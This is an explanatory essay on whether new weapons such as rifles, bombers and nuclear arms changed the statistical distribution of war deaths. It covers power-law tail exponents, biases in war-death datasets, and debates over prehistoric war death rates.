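# How New Weapons Changed the Distribution of War Deaths

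## What it would mean for a weapon to change the distribution of war deaths

The distribution of war deaths is a statistical description of how often wars break out, how many people they kill, and how far the largest of them exceed the rest. Its study goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist who argued in the 1940s that wars start at random, at a steady average rate, and that their sizes follow a simple mathematical law. Richardson's law has no term for weapons. Yet armies have adopted a series of technologies that made killing much easier:

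- Gunpowder: known in China by the ninth century; guns in Europe from the 1320s
- Rifled and rapid-fire weapons: the Minié bullet for rifled muskets, 1849; the Gatling gun, 1862; the Maxim machine gun, 1884
- Poison gas: first large-scale attack, April 1915
- Bombers: first bombs dropped from an airplane in war, 1911; mass raids on cities, 1940–1945
- Nuclear weapons: first use, August 1945; first full test of a hydrogen bomb, 1952

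Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, found that the likelihood of a large war between states had not changed over 200 years, even though weapons had advanced from muskets to hydrogen bombs. In a follow-up chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset called this stability "a profound mystery for which we have no explanation". However, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, did find shifts at around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the World Wars.

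Neither result settles how weapons affected war deaths. A weapon can make every war deadlier without changing the exponent of the tail, the best-known statistic in this literature. A few definitions and some algebra show why.

### The size of a war

Severity means the absolute number of deaths in a war. Most statistical work counts battle deaths, which occur in combat or directly from it, but the main datasets differ on whether to include civilians. The Correlates of War project, the source of Clauset's data, counts soldiers. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such figures leave out civilian and indirect deaths, but use them because military deaths are easier to count reliably. The omission matters a good deal for some weapons, since bombing cities can kill huge numbers of people while adding few military deaths.

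A per-capita death rate divides deaths by a population, and the choice of population can reverse a ranking. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives battle deaths per 10,000 inhabitants of the countries at war. The rate is 141.5 for the First World War and 106.3 for the Second, but 382.4 for the war of 1932–1935 between Paraguay and Bolivia.

Dividing war deaths by world population is a bolder step. Clauset objects that it amounts to assuming that twice as many Canadians would mean proportionally more violence in a war in Yemen. World population has also grown so much in two centuries that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if the absolute size of wars stayed the same. According to the *Hemoclysm Working Paper*, a study by Spagat and van Weezel found a downward shift in war sizes from 1950, but only when measuring size as battle deaths per 100,000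 of world population. For a question about weapons, absolute severity seems the better starting point, since a shell does not kill more people because more people are alive on another continent. But larger populations field larger armies and fill larger cities, so population still matters.

### Heavy tails and power laws

In the Correlates of War data since 1823, the median interstate war caused 7,900 battle deaths. The Second World War caused 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. By contrast, the tallest man on record was less than five times as tall as the shortest.

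A distribution has a heavy tail if very large events are far more common than a bell curve would allow. *Testing Clausewitz* (Cederman, Warren and Sornette, 2011) shows that a bell curve fits battle deaths in wars poorly. It lists 118 wars involving major powers since 1495, with a mean of about 427,000 battle deaths and a standard deviation of about 2.6 million. The Second World War, with 26.5 million battle deaths in the paper's source, is about ten standard deviations above the mean, which would be practically impossible under a bell curve. That war alone accounts for more than half of all the battle deaths on the list.

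A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution with a particularly simple form. Above some tail threshold, x_min, the chance that a war kills at least x people is

P(x) = (x / x_min)^(−(α−1))

Below the threshold, wars can follow some other pattern. α is the tail exponent, and a lower α means a heavier tail. Clauset's fit has α = 1.53 and a threshold of 7,061 battle deaths. Under that fit, about 30 of every 100 wars above the threshold should reach ten times the threshold, 9 should reach a hundred times, and 2 or 3 should reach a thousand times, or about 7 million battle deaths. If α were 2.5, only 3 in 100 would reach ten times the threshold and 1 in 1,000 would reach a hundred times.

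The literature uses two conventions for the exponent, which causes confusion. In one, α is the power in the probability density, which describes how probability is spread over individual sizes and falls as x^(−α). Adding up the density over all sizes from x upward gives the formula above, with its smaller power of α−1. Other authors call that smaller power the exponent. Cederman and colleagues, for example, give 0.65 for wars before 1789 and 0.35 for wars after, which correspond to α = 1.65 and α = 1.35.

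When α is 2 or less, as in all of these fits, an unbounded power law has no finite mean. We can still calculate the average for a list of real wars, but Newman points out that it doesn't reliably predict the average for the next list, because one enormous event can dominate the result.

### Frequency, scale, shape and ceiling

A weapon can change the number of wars before it kills anyone. It can encourage leaders to attack if they expect a quick victory, or deter them if they fear annihilation. This would change the time between wars but not the mix of small and large ones. In Clauset's data, a new interstate war starts every 1.91 years on average. It is hard to predict whether a given weapon will make wars more or less frequent. The conventional view is that wars are more frequent when technology favors the attacker. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) argues that history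 looks more like the reverse, since European wars were more common and, on average, bloodier before the French Revolution than in the nineteenth century, even though the earlier period favored defenders.

A new weapon changes the scale of the distribution if it multiplies deaths by the same factor in small and large wars. A better rifle could do this, since soldiers may carry the same rifle in a border clash and a world war. Deaths would rise in every war, but the ratio of deaths between the largest wars and the others would stay the same.

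A weapon changes the shape of the tail only if it increases deaths by a different proportion in large wars than in small ones. Heavy bombers plausibly add proportionally more to large wars, since only a state in a long industrial war builds them by the thousand. Suppose the factor by which a weapon multiplies deaths doubles with every thousandfold increase in the size of the war. Each death toll x then becomes proportional to x^1.1, and α−1 shrinks by a factor of 1.1. This lowers α from 1.53 to about 1.48, so the largest wars become even larger relative to the rest.

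The remaining feature is the ceiling, the largest number of deaths that a war could cause with the weapons and population of its time, whether or not such a war has happened. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) note that no war can kill more people than exist, 7.2 billion when they wrote. The true mean number of deaths per war must therefore be finite, even if the power law implies otherwise, and they estimate that it is at least 1.5 times the average of the wars on record. They also explain that the limit is hard to detect when the largest observed war lies far below it, because the data then look practically the same with or without a limit.

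So a weapon can raise the ceiling without altering any war on record. Some arithmetic with Clauset's exponent illustrates how hard such a change can be to detect. Suppose the power law holds up to a ceiling of 100 million battle deaths, and a new weapon raises the ceiling to 1 billion. The expected toll of a war in the tail roughly triples, from about 0.7 million to about 2.1 million. Yet only about 1 in 220 of these wars would exceed the old ceiling, and there is about a four-in-five chance that none of 51 such wars (the number in Clauset's tail) would do so. If the weapon also frightened states into fighting a third as many wars, expected deaths per century would stay about the same, and historians would most likely notice only that wars had become rarer. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example, though this arithmetic doesn't depend on how many people a nuclear war would kill.

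### A weapon ten times as deadly

Take a weapon that multiplies the deaths in every war by 10 and changes nothing else. A war now kills at least x people if it would previously have killed at least x/10. Above the new threshold, which is also ten times higher, the chance becomes

P_new(x) = (x / (10 × x_min))^(−(α−1)) = 10^(α−1) × P_old(x)

Multiplying every war's deaths by 10 leaves the power of x unchanged, so α stays the same. The new factor in front is 10^0.53, or about 3.4, when α = 1.53, so wars above any given size in the tail become about 3.4 times as common. This is because wars that now pass 1 million deaths would have passed 100,000 before, and wars above 100,000 were about 3.4 times as common as wars above 1 million. On a chart with logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line, the line shifts but keeps its slope.

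The exponent can therefore stay the same even if lethality rises tenfold or a hundredfold, so a stable exponent does not show that weapons made no difference.

If weapons stayed the same but wars became 3.4 times as frequent, the number of large wars would rise by as much as it would if weapons became ten times as lethal. The tail alone therefore cannot distinguish deadlier wars from more frequent ones. In a complete record, the median should distinguish them, because it would grow tenfold if wars became deadlier and stay the same if they only became more frequent. But the Correlates of War list includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A tenfold rise in lethality would push clashes that used to kill between 100 and 999 people over that threshold, and adding them would pull the median back down.

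Clauset bases his case for stability on both the exponent and a comparison of how large wars accumulated over time with what an unchanging process would produce. A sudden tenfold increase in the scale of wars should appear in that comparison as a 3.4-fold increase in the count of large wars. The comparison is much less able to detect a rise in lethality that was offset by something else, such as fewer wars, earlier surrenders, or troops learning to spread out and dig in.

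### Estimating the exponent

The standard way to get α from a list of wars is the maximum-likelihood estimate, also known as the Hill estimator. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, give it as

α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

Here n is the number of wars at or above the threshold, x_i is the size of the i-th war, and the sum runs over all n wars. The estimate depends on how far above the threshold the wars lie on a logarithmic scale. The farther above it they lie, the lower the estimate and the heavier the tail.

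Suppose five wars killed 10,000, 20,000, 50,000, 200,000 and 1 million people, and the threshold is 10,000. The natural logarithms of each toll divided by the threshold add up to 9.9, so α̂ is 1 + 5/9.9, or about 1.5. If all five tolls and the threshold were ten times larger, the ratios would stay the same, and so would the estimate.

The approximate standard error of the estimate is (α̂−1)/√n. For the five invented wars this is 0.23, which is too large to be very useful. For the 51 wars in Clauset's tail it is 0.53/√51, or 0.07, which is the margin he reports.

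Researchers used to fit a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes instead, and some still do. Newman tried this on a million random numbers he had generated with α = 2.5. The line gave an estimate of 2.26, with an apparent error of only 0.02, while the Hill formula gave 2.500.

The formula returns an exponent whether or not the data follow a power law, so Clauset, Shalizi and Newman separately test the fit and compare the power law with rival distributions. The standard error reflects only random variation in the sample, not a badly chosen threshold or historians' errors about how many people died.

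Even at face value, a standard error of ±0.07 is too large for reliably detecting a weapon's effect. The imagined weapon whose multiplier doubles with every thousandfold increase in war size would shift α by only 0.05. Comparing two periods is harder still. If 51 wars are split into an earlier and a later half, the exponent for each half has a standard error of about 0.11, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.15. The two exponents would have to differ by roughly 0.3 to meet the usual 95 percent standard. A rise that large, from 1.53 to 1.83, would make wars of a thousand times the threshold size about eight times rarer among the wars in the tail.

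## War-death datasets and what they miss

Those margins of error depend on a complete list of wars with accurate death tolls, and no such list exists. Scholars have compiled several partial ones, which differ in their start dates, the wars they include and whose deaths they count. Some of these choices make earlier wars look rarer or smaller than they were, which exaggerates the effect of later weapons, while others hide that effect.

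### The main sources

The Conflict Catalog, by the political scientist Peter Brecke, goes back furthest, covering violent conflicts worldwide from 1400 to 2000. Its death counts include civilians and victims of disease and starvation. Brecke chose 1400 partly because the data for earlier centuries were even worse. According to Our World in Data's *Global deaths in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2026), he calls the catalog "an unfinished product" and can easily believe it would grow by 20 percent or more if he added the material he already has.

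*War in the Modern Great Power System* (Levy 1983) is narrower, covering only the international wars of the great powers from 1495 to 1975. It defines a great power as a state that has much more military capability than most, can use force beyond its borders, and is recognized as a great power by other states. *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815* (Levy 1994) requires an average of 1,000 battle deaths a year, to exclude long conflicts with little fighting.

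The Correlates of War project starts its data in 1816 because its founders, J. David Singer and Melvin Small, thought a distinctive international system had emerged after the Napoleonic Wars. Under the current rules, set out in Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War*, a war needs 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months, counting soldiers who died of wounds or of disease in the war zone. The project keeps separate lists of wars between states, wars of states against outside groups (mostly colonial wars), wars within states, and wars in which no state took part. Clauset and many others use only the list of wars between states, which has 95 entries.

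*A Revised List of Wars Between and Within Independent States, 1816-2002* (Gleditsch 2004) adapts the project's lists to a broader definition of an independent state. Jason Lyall's Project Mars, published in 2020, drops the requirement that belligerents be states. It lists 252 conventional wars (wars in which organized militaries fought each other directly) and gives reasons for leaving out 90 borderline cases. More than 100 researchers worked on it in adversarial teams, using at least ten sources for each death estimate.

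The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden is the standard source for recent wars. The *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) describes the latest release, which covers 1989 to 2025. The dataset includes civilians killed in crossfire or bombardment but excludes deaths from attacks aimed only at civilians, hunger, and disease.

| Dataset | Years | Conflicts covered | Minimum size | Deaths counted |
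|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict Catalog | 1400–2000 | Violent political conflicts of all kinds | 32 deaths in a year | Soldiers and civilians, including disease and starvation |
| Great-power wars | 1495–1975 | International wars of the great powers | Average of 1,000 battle deaths a year | Battle-connected deaths |
| Project Mars | 1800–2011 | Conventional wars, with or without states | 500 battlefield deaths over the whole war | Soldiers killed in battle |
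| Correlates of War | 1816–2007, later for some types | Wars between, within and outside states, on separate lists | 1,000 battle deaths in twelve months | Soldiers, including deaths from wounds and disease |
| Revised list of wars | 1816–2002, later extended to 2010 | Interstate and civil wars | 1,000 battle deaths | Mostly the Correlates of War figures |
| Uppsala battle-related deaths | 1989–2025 | Conflicts involving at least one government | 25 deaths in a calendar year | Soldiers and civilians killed in the fighting |

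Agreement between these datasets is weaker confirmation than it looks, because some of them share sources. Our World in Data's *How major sources collect data on conflicts and conflict deaths* notes that both Project Mars and the Conflict Catalog draw on Correlates of War, and that several datasets use the same encyclopedias of war.

### Missing wars

For the years up to 1919, Correlates of War counts a state as part of its system only if Britain and France recognized it diplomatically. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, shows that this rule leaves many wars off the interstate list. The list has just 38 wars between 1816 and 1913, of which 16 were purely European and another 12 involved a European country. It has none in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, and none involving China before 1884, so it omits the Opium Wars. The American Civil War is also missing because it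 was not between recognized states, but Correlates of War includes it on a separate list of wars within states.

The rule makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful and any later rise in warfare look too steep. Project Mars lists a new war about every ten months, more than twice the rate in Clauset's data. Even the direction of the trend differs between Correlates of War and Project Mars. Interstate wars in Correlates of War broke out half as often in the nineteenth century as after 1950, while conventional wars in Project Mars broke out almost twice as often in the earlier period.

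The project's colonial list only partly solves the problem. Singer and Small originally counted only the recognized state's losses, which had to average 1,000 a year for a war to qualify. A colonial army with better weapons would lose fewer soldiers, so its war was less likely to be included, which is a serious defect in a record of what rifles and machine guns did. In 1997 the project began to count deaths on both sides, which according to Sarkees significantly increased the number of colonial wars. But Singer and Small had left out the other side because its dead "often went uncounted or unrecorded", and the new rule could not supply the missing numbers.

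Other scholars have tried to improve the interstate list. *Wars are becoming less frequent* (Gleditsch and Pickering 2014) uses an updated version of the revised list, which adds wars fought by China and the South American states. The Historical Conflict Dataset, documented in *HCD codebook v1*, also covers many more non-Western states in the nineteenth century. *A deeper look at interstate war data* presents a list that keeps the Correlates of War rules but corrects what its compilers call a high number of coding errors.

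Start dates cause a similar bias. A list that starts in 1816 just misses the Napoleonic Wars, so researchers who use it compare every later period with an unusually quiet baseline. The first war on the interstate list is actually the Franco-Spanish War of 1823. Project Mars starts in 1800, so it includes the Napoleonic Wars but not the French Revolutionary Wars or the Seven Years' War. Researchers using either source to measure the effect of industrial weapons would tend to overestimate it.

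End dates have the opposite effect. Every dataset in the table except Uppsala's ends in 2014 or earlier, which makes the nuclear age look more peaceful than it has been. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) recorded 94,700 deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2025 alone. It also counted eight conflicts between states that year, the most in its series, which begins in 1946. A conflict needs only 25 deaths to be counted, so these eight are not necessarily wars in the Correlates of War sense.

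Older records also have more gaps. A large war leaves more traces than a small one, so most of the missing wars are probably small. If so, datasets undercount the wars of the early centuries and overstate their typical size. The gaps affect a fit to the tail less, since it excludes wars below a size threshold.

### Which deaths count

By their stated definitions, battle deaths in Correlates of War include deaths from disease and killed in action in Project Mars does not, though Spagat and colleagues appear to treat the two measures as the same. The difference matters for comparisons between eras because in every American war before the Second World War, infectious disease killed more American military personnel than the enemy did. If an army loses 10,000 soldiers in combat and 20,000 to disease, Correlates of War should record 30,000 deaths and Project Mars 10,000. If better sanitation then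 prevents all the disease, the first figure falls by two-thirds and the second stays the same, even though neither side's weapons have changed.

Including disease makes older wars look deadlier and can mask an increase in the killing power of weapons. Spagat and colleagues argue that leaving it out strongly biases the data against finding a decline in war, because war deaths from disease have fallen dramatically. Both points are correct, but the first is about weapons and the second is about war as a whole.

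Our World in Data explains that Correlates of War leaves out civilian deaths partly because they have become more common, so including them would make eras harder to compare. But if new weapons helped make civilian deaths more common, the dataset misses part of those weapons' effect.

The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China that ended in 1864, shows how much the measures can differ. Project Mars records roughly 100,000 killed in action. The usual estimate for all deaths is about 20 million, 200 times as many, and Fagan and colleagues found published totals ranging from 10 million to 70 million. Famine and disease account for much of the gap, but perhaps not all, since one of their sources gives 5 million military deaths.

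Correlates of War divides the Taiping Rebellion into two wars and lists neither as interstate. Battle deaths in the first phase are unknown. For the second, the project records 26,000 deaths on the government side, 85,000 Taiping and 25 British, or about 111,000 in total, although Spagat and colleagues describe the same entry as roughly a quarter of a million.

On the lower of these figures, the Second World War was about 150 times as large as the second phase of the rebellion, and nothing in nineteenth-century China came near it. By total deaths, with around 60 million in the Second World War, it was only about three times as large as the whole rebellion, which took place twenty years before the Maxim gun. Whether industrial weapons made the largest wars far larger than before therefore depends on which deaths are counted.

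### Errors, splits and mergers

Even when sources use the same definition, their numbers can be badly wrong. Sarkees warns that one source may report two or three times as many deaths as another for the same war, and that governments have reasons to inflate or minimize the losses on either side. Spagat and colleagues give the example of the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–1988. Correlates of War overstates its battle deaths at least twofold, which makes it the third-largest war on the interstate list and makes the nuclear age look bloodier than it was.

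One such error hardly affects the tail exponent, α. Halving the toll of a single war in Clauset's tail would move α from 1.530 to about 1.534, a change that is a small fraction of its standard error. Totals and averages are much more sensitive to such errors.

Systematic errors are harder to dismiss. The battle deaths in the project's lists of civil and colonial wars often look more like estimates of all excess deaths, so combining those lists with the interstate one mixes two kinds of number. Fagan and colleagues used all the lists, so their analysis has this problem. Uppsala's researchers, by contrast, take the lower figure when they can't tell which report is more reliable. Pettersson acknowledges that the media miss numerous events, and thinks the true toll is very unlikely to be below Uppsala's best estimate. This caution makes recent wars look smaller relative to older ones, at least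 if the people who compiled the older figures were less cautious.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one war. Fagan and colleagues ask whether the fronts of the Second World War should be separate events, or whether both world wars should be treated as a single war. Under the detailed rules of Correlates of War, a break in the fighting of more than a year ends a war, and any later fighting counts as a new one. If the party doing most of the killing changes in a way that alters the type of war, the war ends on one list and begins on another.

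The Conflict Catalog breaks big conflicts into smaller ones, while Correlates of War keeps each world war whole. Splitting a war doesn't change the total number of deaths, but it increases the number of wars and reduces the size of the largest. A researcher who used the catalog for the early centuries and Correlates of War for the later ones might see the largest wars grow only because the two datasets divide wars differently.

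The choice of unit can reverse a trend. Two economic historians, Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf, claimed that wars between states were becoming more frequent. They had used a companion dataset of militarized disputes, which includes threats and shows of force. In that dataset each world war is one event, while disputes over the Spratly Islands, about five square kilometers of land in the South China Sea, make up 12. Canada's seizure of four American fishing boats in 1997 counts as a use of force. Gleditsch and Pickering responded by counting only wars, and found a decline.

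### Military medicine

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argued in 2014 that much of the apparent decline in battle deaths reflects better medicine. Soldiers who would once have died now survive with injuries, so a death count can fall even if the fighting is as violent as ever. As *Is War Less Deadly?* summarizes her argument, about three soldiers used to be wounded for every one killed, and for modern militaries such as that of the United States the ratio is now closer to ten to one.

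If a war leaves 5,000 people dead or wounded, with three wounded for every death, 1,250 die. That is enough for Correlates of War to count it as a war if the deaths fall within twelve months. With ten wounded for every death, about 450 die, too few even for the lower threshold of Project Mars. Better medical care can therefore remove whole wars from these datasets as well as lower the death counts of those that remain.

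Correlates of War uses a conversion that works in the other direction. When its researchers find only a casualty total, they assume three wounded for every death, whatever the date of the war. They would therefore give the modern war 1,250 deaths instead of 450. The ratio comes from Gaston Bodart's study of nineteenth-century wars, which found about 10 killed for every 35 wounded, with 10 to 15 percent of the wounded dying later. Sarkees calls this very close to three to one, but his figures work out to between 2 and 2.3 surviving wounded per death. The conversion may therefore understate deaths in the older wars and overstate them in recent ones.

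Spagat and colleagues accept that medicine has had the effect Fazal describes, at least in relatively rich countries, but not that this counts against a decline of war. In their view, saving lives through science and organization is part of how battle deaths fell. They compare this to maternal mortality, where better technology and organization explain much of the improvement, but the improvement is still real.

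This reply works for the question of how many people wars kill, but it is much less helpful for judging weapons. The number of deaths depends on how many people a weapon hits and on what share of them die, and medicine reduces only the second. Going from three wounded per death to ten cuts deaths by a factor of 2.75 for the same total of killed and wounded. If this happened in every war, wars above any given size in the tail would become about 1.7 times rarer. A weapon that hit 2.75 times as many people would cancel the change, and neither effect would be visible in the death record. The medical improvement Fazal describes therefore makes it hard to measure lethality from deaths, even if Spagat and colleagues are right about the decline of war.

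### Which transitions the data can test

Nuclear weapons are the easiest case in one respect, because several lists cover long periods before and after 1945. Project Mars has 203 wars that began between 1800 and 1950 and 49 that began from 1951 to 2011. Researchers can use these data to test whether wars became rarer or smaller in the nuclear age. The data cannot show how large a nuclear war would be, since none of the lists contains a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

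The lists again include wars from before and after the introduction of poison gas and bombing. But bombers, gas and the mass use of machine guns all came within a few years of one another, along with the mobilization of whole economies for war, so a list of wars cannot separate their effects. Most of the lists also omit civilians killed by bombing. The Conflict Catalog includes them for the whole twentieth century, though its compiler considers it unfinished.

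Project Mars is the best source for studying the effects of rifles and machine guns. It covers almost half a century of wars before the Minié bullet of 1849, including the Napoleonic Wars, and it includes the colonial campaigns that the interstate list leaves out. The interstate list starts only 26 years before the Minié bullet and has few wars from that period.

None of these datasets can show the effect of gunpowder's arrival. Levy's list begins in 1495, about 170 years after guns appeared in Europe, when armies already had gunpowder artillery. The Conflict Catalog starts earlier, but still some 75 years after guns appeared in Europe and centuries after gunpowder weapons appeared in China. Both can show whether wars grew as cannon and muskets improved, but neither includes a period without guns for comparison. Evidence on violence without guns comes mainly from skeletons and ethnography,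 which provide per-capita death rates instead of lists of wars.

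## War death rates before and outside states

By most published estimates, small societies without governments lost a larger share of their people to war than modern states did, even though they fought with spears, clubs and bows. Anthropologists dispute both the numbers and what they mean, but if the estimates are right, the killing power of weapons does not by itself decide how many people die in war.

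### How bones and killings become rates

Archaeologists look for signs of violent death in burials, such as arrowheads lodged in bone, severed limbs, or several people buried at once. Dividing the number of skeletons with such signs by the number of all skeletons gives the share of deaths due to violence. Ethnographers, who study living peoples, instead count the killings that they witness or that people remember. They can divide these by all deaths, or by the size of the group and the number of years to get a yearly per-capita rate. The two measures are related:

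yearly rate = share of deaths due to war × share of the group that dies each year

Suppose 3.5 percent of a group dies each year from all causes, and war accounts for 14 percent of those deaths. War then kills 0.49 percent of the group each year, or 490 per 100,000. In a band of 100 people, that is about one war death every two years.

Estimates of violence based on skeletons can be too low because many wounds leave no mark on bone. Studies of soldiers whom US Army surgeons treated during the Indian Wars found that fewer than a third of arrows struck bone, and that 61 percent of fatal arrow wounds were to the abdomen. Many skeletons are also badly incomplete. One museum collection from California holds the remains of 2,185 prehistoric people but lacks more than 90 percent of their bones.

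Other biases inflate the estimates. Researchers may be more likely to study and publish a cemetery full of arrowheads than one without any. A fractured skull also doesn't show whether the killer came from another group or the victim's own, so some murders may be counted as war deaths.

### Keeley, Bowles and Pinker

The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley challenged the idea of a peaceful past in *War Before Civilization* (1996), which became the standard source for these estimates. Bowles (2009) assembled a new, stricter dataset that excluded farmers, herders and mounted hunters in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* Of the 34 sources he examined, 14 had unrepresentative, unreliable or inadequate data, though he could re-estimate the figures he needed for three of these. He also excluded skeletal evidence from sites with fewer than ten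 individuals.

His final sample has 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic cases. War accounts for an average of 14 percent of deaths in each group, somewhat less than estimates from Keeley's data. The share varies widely, from 46 percent at site 117 in Nubia, also called Jebel Sahaba, to 3 percent at a cemetery nearby. Among the ethnographic cases, it ranges from 4 percent for the Anbara of northern Australia to 30 percent for the Ache of Paraguay. Most foragers fought with their hunting weapons, so these high shares did not require specialized weapons of war.

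The psychologist Steven Pinker brought such numbers to a wide audience in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He combined cases from Keeley and Bowles into a list of 21 prehistoric sites, and separately compared yearly war death rates in 27 nonstate societies, which averaged 524 per 100,000. According to Pinker, even in their most war-torn centuries, modern Western countries suffered at most about a quarter of that rate. He credits the first states with a roughly fivefold fall in violent deaths.

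### Unrepresentative cases and ordinary murders

The anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson checked each of the 21 prehistoric cases in a 2015 chapter, "Pinker's List", which Godfrey (2019) quotes at length in *Challenging Steven Pinker's Better Angels View of Human Nature*. Ferguson rejects seven cases: one has no war deaths, three have only one instance of violent death, and three duplicate other entries. He accepts the other 14 as cases of multiple violent deaths but considers them wildly unrepresentative. Three of these are European sites from the Mesolithic, a period with a reputation for violence. Four are from the Pacific coast of North America, which was more violent than any other region of the continent with a long archaeological record.

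Four of the rejected cases appear in Bowles's table, with shares of 0, 3, 4 and 30 percent. Removing them would raise, not lower, his archaeological average, from about 13.5 to 15 percent. The objection about selection is more serious. Ferguson surveyed the whole archaeological record of Europe and the Near East and found regions with no sign of war for millennia. A list of known massacre sites leaves out those regions, so it cannot give an average for the whole period.

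Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg object to counting homicide as war. In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War* (2013), they examined killings in 21 foraging societies and found that lone individuals had committed more than half of them. They classified most of the killings as homicides and a minority as war. Bowles's definition excludes attacks by lone individuals, but it still counts as war any event in which members of one group band together to harm one or more members of another. He acknowledges that the term fits ambushes and revenge murders poorly. Under his definition, three men who kill someone from another group have fought a war, whereas the Correlates of War project requires 1,000 battle deaths.

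These objections could erase the gap between nonstate and state societies. Bowles's table of individual cases gives shares of adult deaths. If half of all deaths were of children, none of them in war, an adult share of 14 percent would be only 7 percent of all deaths. If half of the killings were homicides rather than war deaths, the share would fall to 3.5 percent, and the yearly rate in the earlier example would drop from 490 to about 120 per 100,000, close to Pinker's figure for the most war-torn Western countries. Both halvings are hypothetical, and correcting for wounds that left no mark on bone would raise the rate again, but they show that Pinker's ranking is not secure.

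Even the reduced rate, however, would mean that people with spears and bows killed each other about as fast as industrial states did in their worst centuries. Ferguson's 14 remaining cases are enough to show that simple weapons can produce high death rates, even if he is right that most prehistoric people never saw a war.

Population growth provides a different kind of archaeological evidence. *1000 years of population, warfare, and climate change in pre-Columbian societies* uses radiocarbon dates to track population in the Central Andes, where nobody had guns or steel. In the southern part of the region, models that included the intensity of warfare explained more than three times as much of the variation in population growth as models based on climate. This correlation doesn't measure war deaths, but it suggests that war without modern weapons could be destructive enough to limit the growth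 of whole populations.

### How losses grow with population

Some anthropologists accept that small societies often had higher death rates but deny that they were more violent. Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017), in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, fitted three power laws. These describe how one quantity grows with another, unlike the power laws for the sizes of wars. P is the population of a society, W the number of people it commits to fighting, C the deaths in a single conflict, and G a country's deaths in a world war:

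W = 0.10 × P^0.86

C = 0.04 × W^1.18

G = 0.29 × P^0.82

An exponent below 1 means the quantity grows more slowly than population, so its share of the population falls as population grows. An exponent of 1 would keep the share constant. The table applies the formulas to a band of 100 people and a state of 10 million.

| | Band of 100 | State of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 5 (5.2% of population) | 105,000 (1.0%) |
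| Deaths in one conflict | 0.3 (0.28%) | 34,000 (0.34%) |
| Deaths in a world war | No comparable data | 159,000 (1.6%) |

The state has 100,000 times as many people as the band but only about 20,000 times as many fighters. Deaths per fighter are about six times higher in the state, which roughly offsets its smaller share of fighters, so the two societies lose nearly the same share of their people in a single conflict. The product of the two exponents, 0.86 × 1.18, is about 1.01, which means deaths in a conflict rise almost in proportion to population.

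The evidence that larger societies lose a smaller share comes from the third formula, which is based on 65 entries for countries in the two world wars. Its exponent is 0.82, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.03. Because the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no decline in the share lost as societies get larger.

The evidence for a fall in the share of fighters also has a problem, because Oka and colleagues observed all their small-scale societies during active conflict, while many of their states were at peace. When they compared the small-scale societies with states that were fighting or had compulsory service, they found no significant difference in investment in war. But their measure of investment already allows for the share of fighters to fall as populations grow. At the same score of 0.95, a band of 100 would send 8 percent of its people to fight and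 a state of 10 million about 4.5 percent. The comparison also included only 18 small-scale societies, so it could easily miss a real difference.

Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 article in *Current Anthropology*. They compared 24 nonstate societies with 19 countries that fought in the First World War, 22 that fought in the Second, and 11 chimpanzee communities (*Modern civilization doesn't diminish violence*, 2017). Larger human populations lost more people each year but a smaller percentage. Larger chimpanzee communities also lost a smaller percentage, but the number of deaths was unrelated to community size. Falk and Hildebolt argue that small societies are more vulnerable to violence because they are small, not because their members are more violent.

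Pinker disagrees, citing in Science News' *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time* yearly death rates of around 4 to 8 percent in nonstate societies, against at most 2.5 percent for countries in the First World War and 1.5 percent for those in the Second. He also argues that population size cannot explain why the Soviet Union lost nearly 1 percent of its people a year in the Second World War while India, which was far from the main fighting, lost almost none.

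His second point is convincing, but no society could sustain war death rates of 4 to 8 percent a year for long. A group that lost 8 percent of its people to war every year would halve in about eight years if births only matched other deaths. Rates this high must come from exceptional periods, and ethnographers who study a small group during such a period will overestimate its long-run rate.

Falk and Hildebolt's argument also has a gap, because small size makes death rates more erratic but doesn't by itself raise the average. One killing in a band of 100 amounts to a rate of 1,000 per 100,000. If everyone in 100,000 such bands had a 1 in 200 chance of dying in war each year, some bands would lose several people in a year and many would lose nobody, yet together they would lose the same share as a state of 10 million with the same risk. Small size can therefore explain why the highest recorded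 rates come from small groups, but a higher average needs another cause, such as more frequent fighting or a biased choice of groups to study.

### What spears and clubs can show about later weapons

How often societies fought could account for much of the difference. Under the formulas of Oka and colleagues, a band of 100 that fought twice a year would lose about 570 people per 100,000 annually, close to Pinker's average. A state of 10 million would lose a slightly larger share in each conflict but would have to fight nearly two such wars every year to match the band's rate. A society with weak weapons and constant raids can therefore have a higher death rate than one with machine guns and long periods of peace. The political scientist Azar Gat, in the same Science News article, attributes much of the decline in violence under early states to government and law enforcement, which reduced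 murders and blood feuds. Fewer murders and feuds would lower the death rate without any change in weapons.

Researchers disagree about whether weapons explain why the number of war deaths grows with population. In Pacific Standard's *What a Doomsday Clock Represents in Troubled Times*, Falk suggests that larger societies have enough experts to develop better weapons and strategies, which leads to larger losses in the most extreme wars. Yet she and Hildebolt found that war deaths grew with population in nearly the same way in nonstate societies as in the countries that fought the world wars. If better weapons were the main reason, deaths should have grown much less with population in societies that had only simple weapons.

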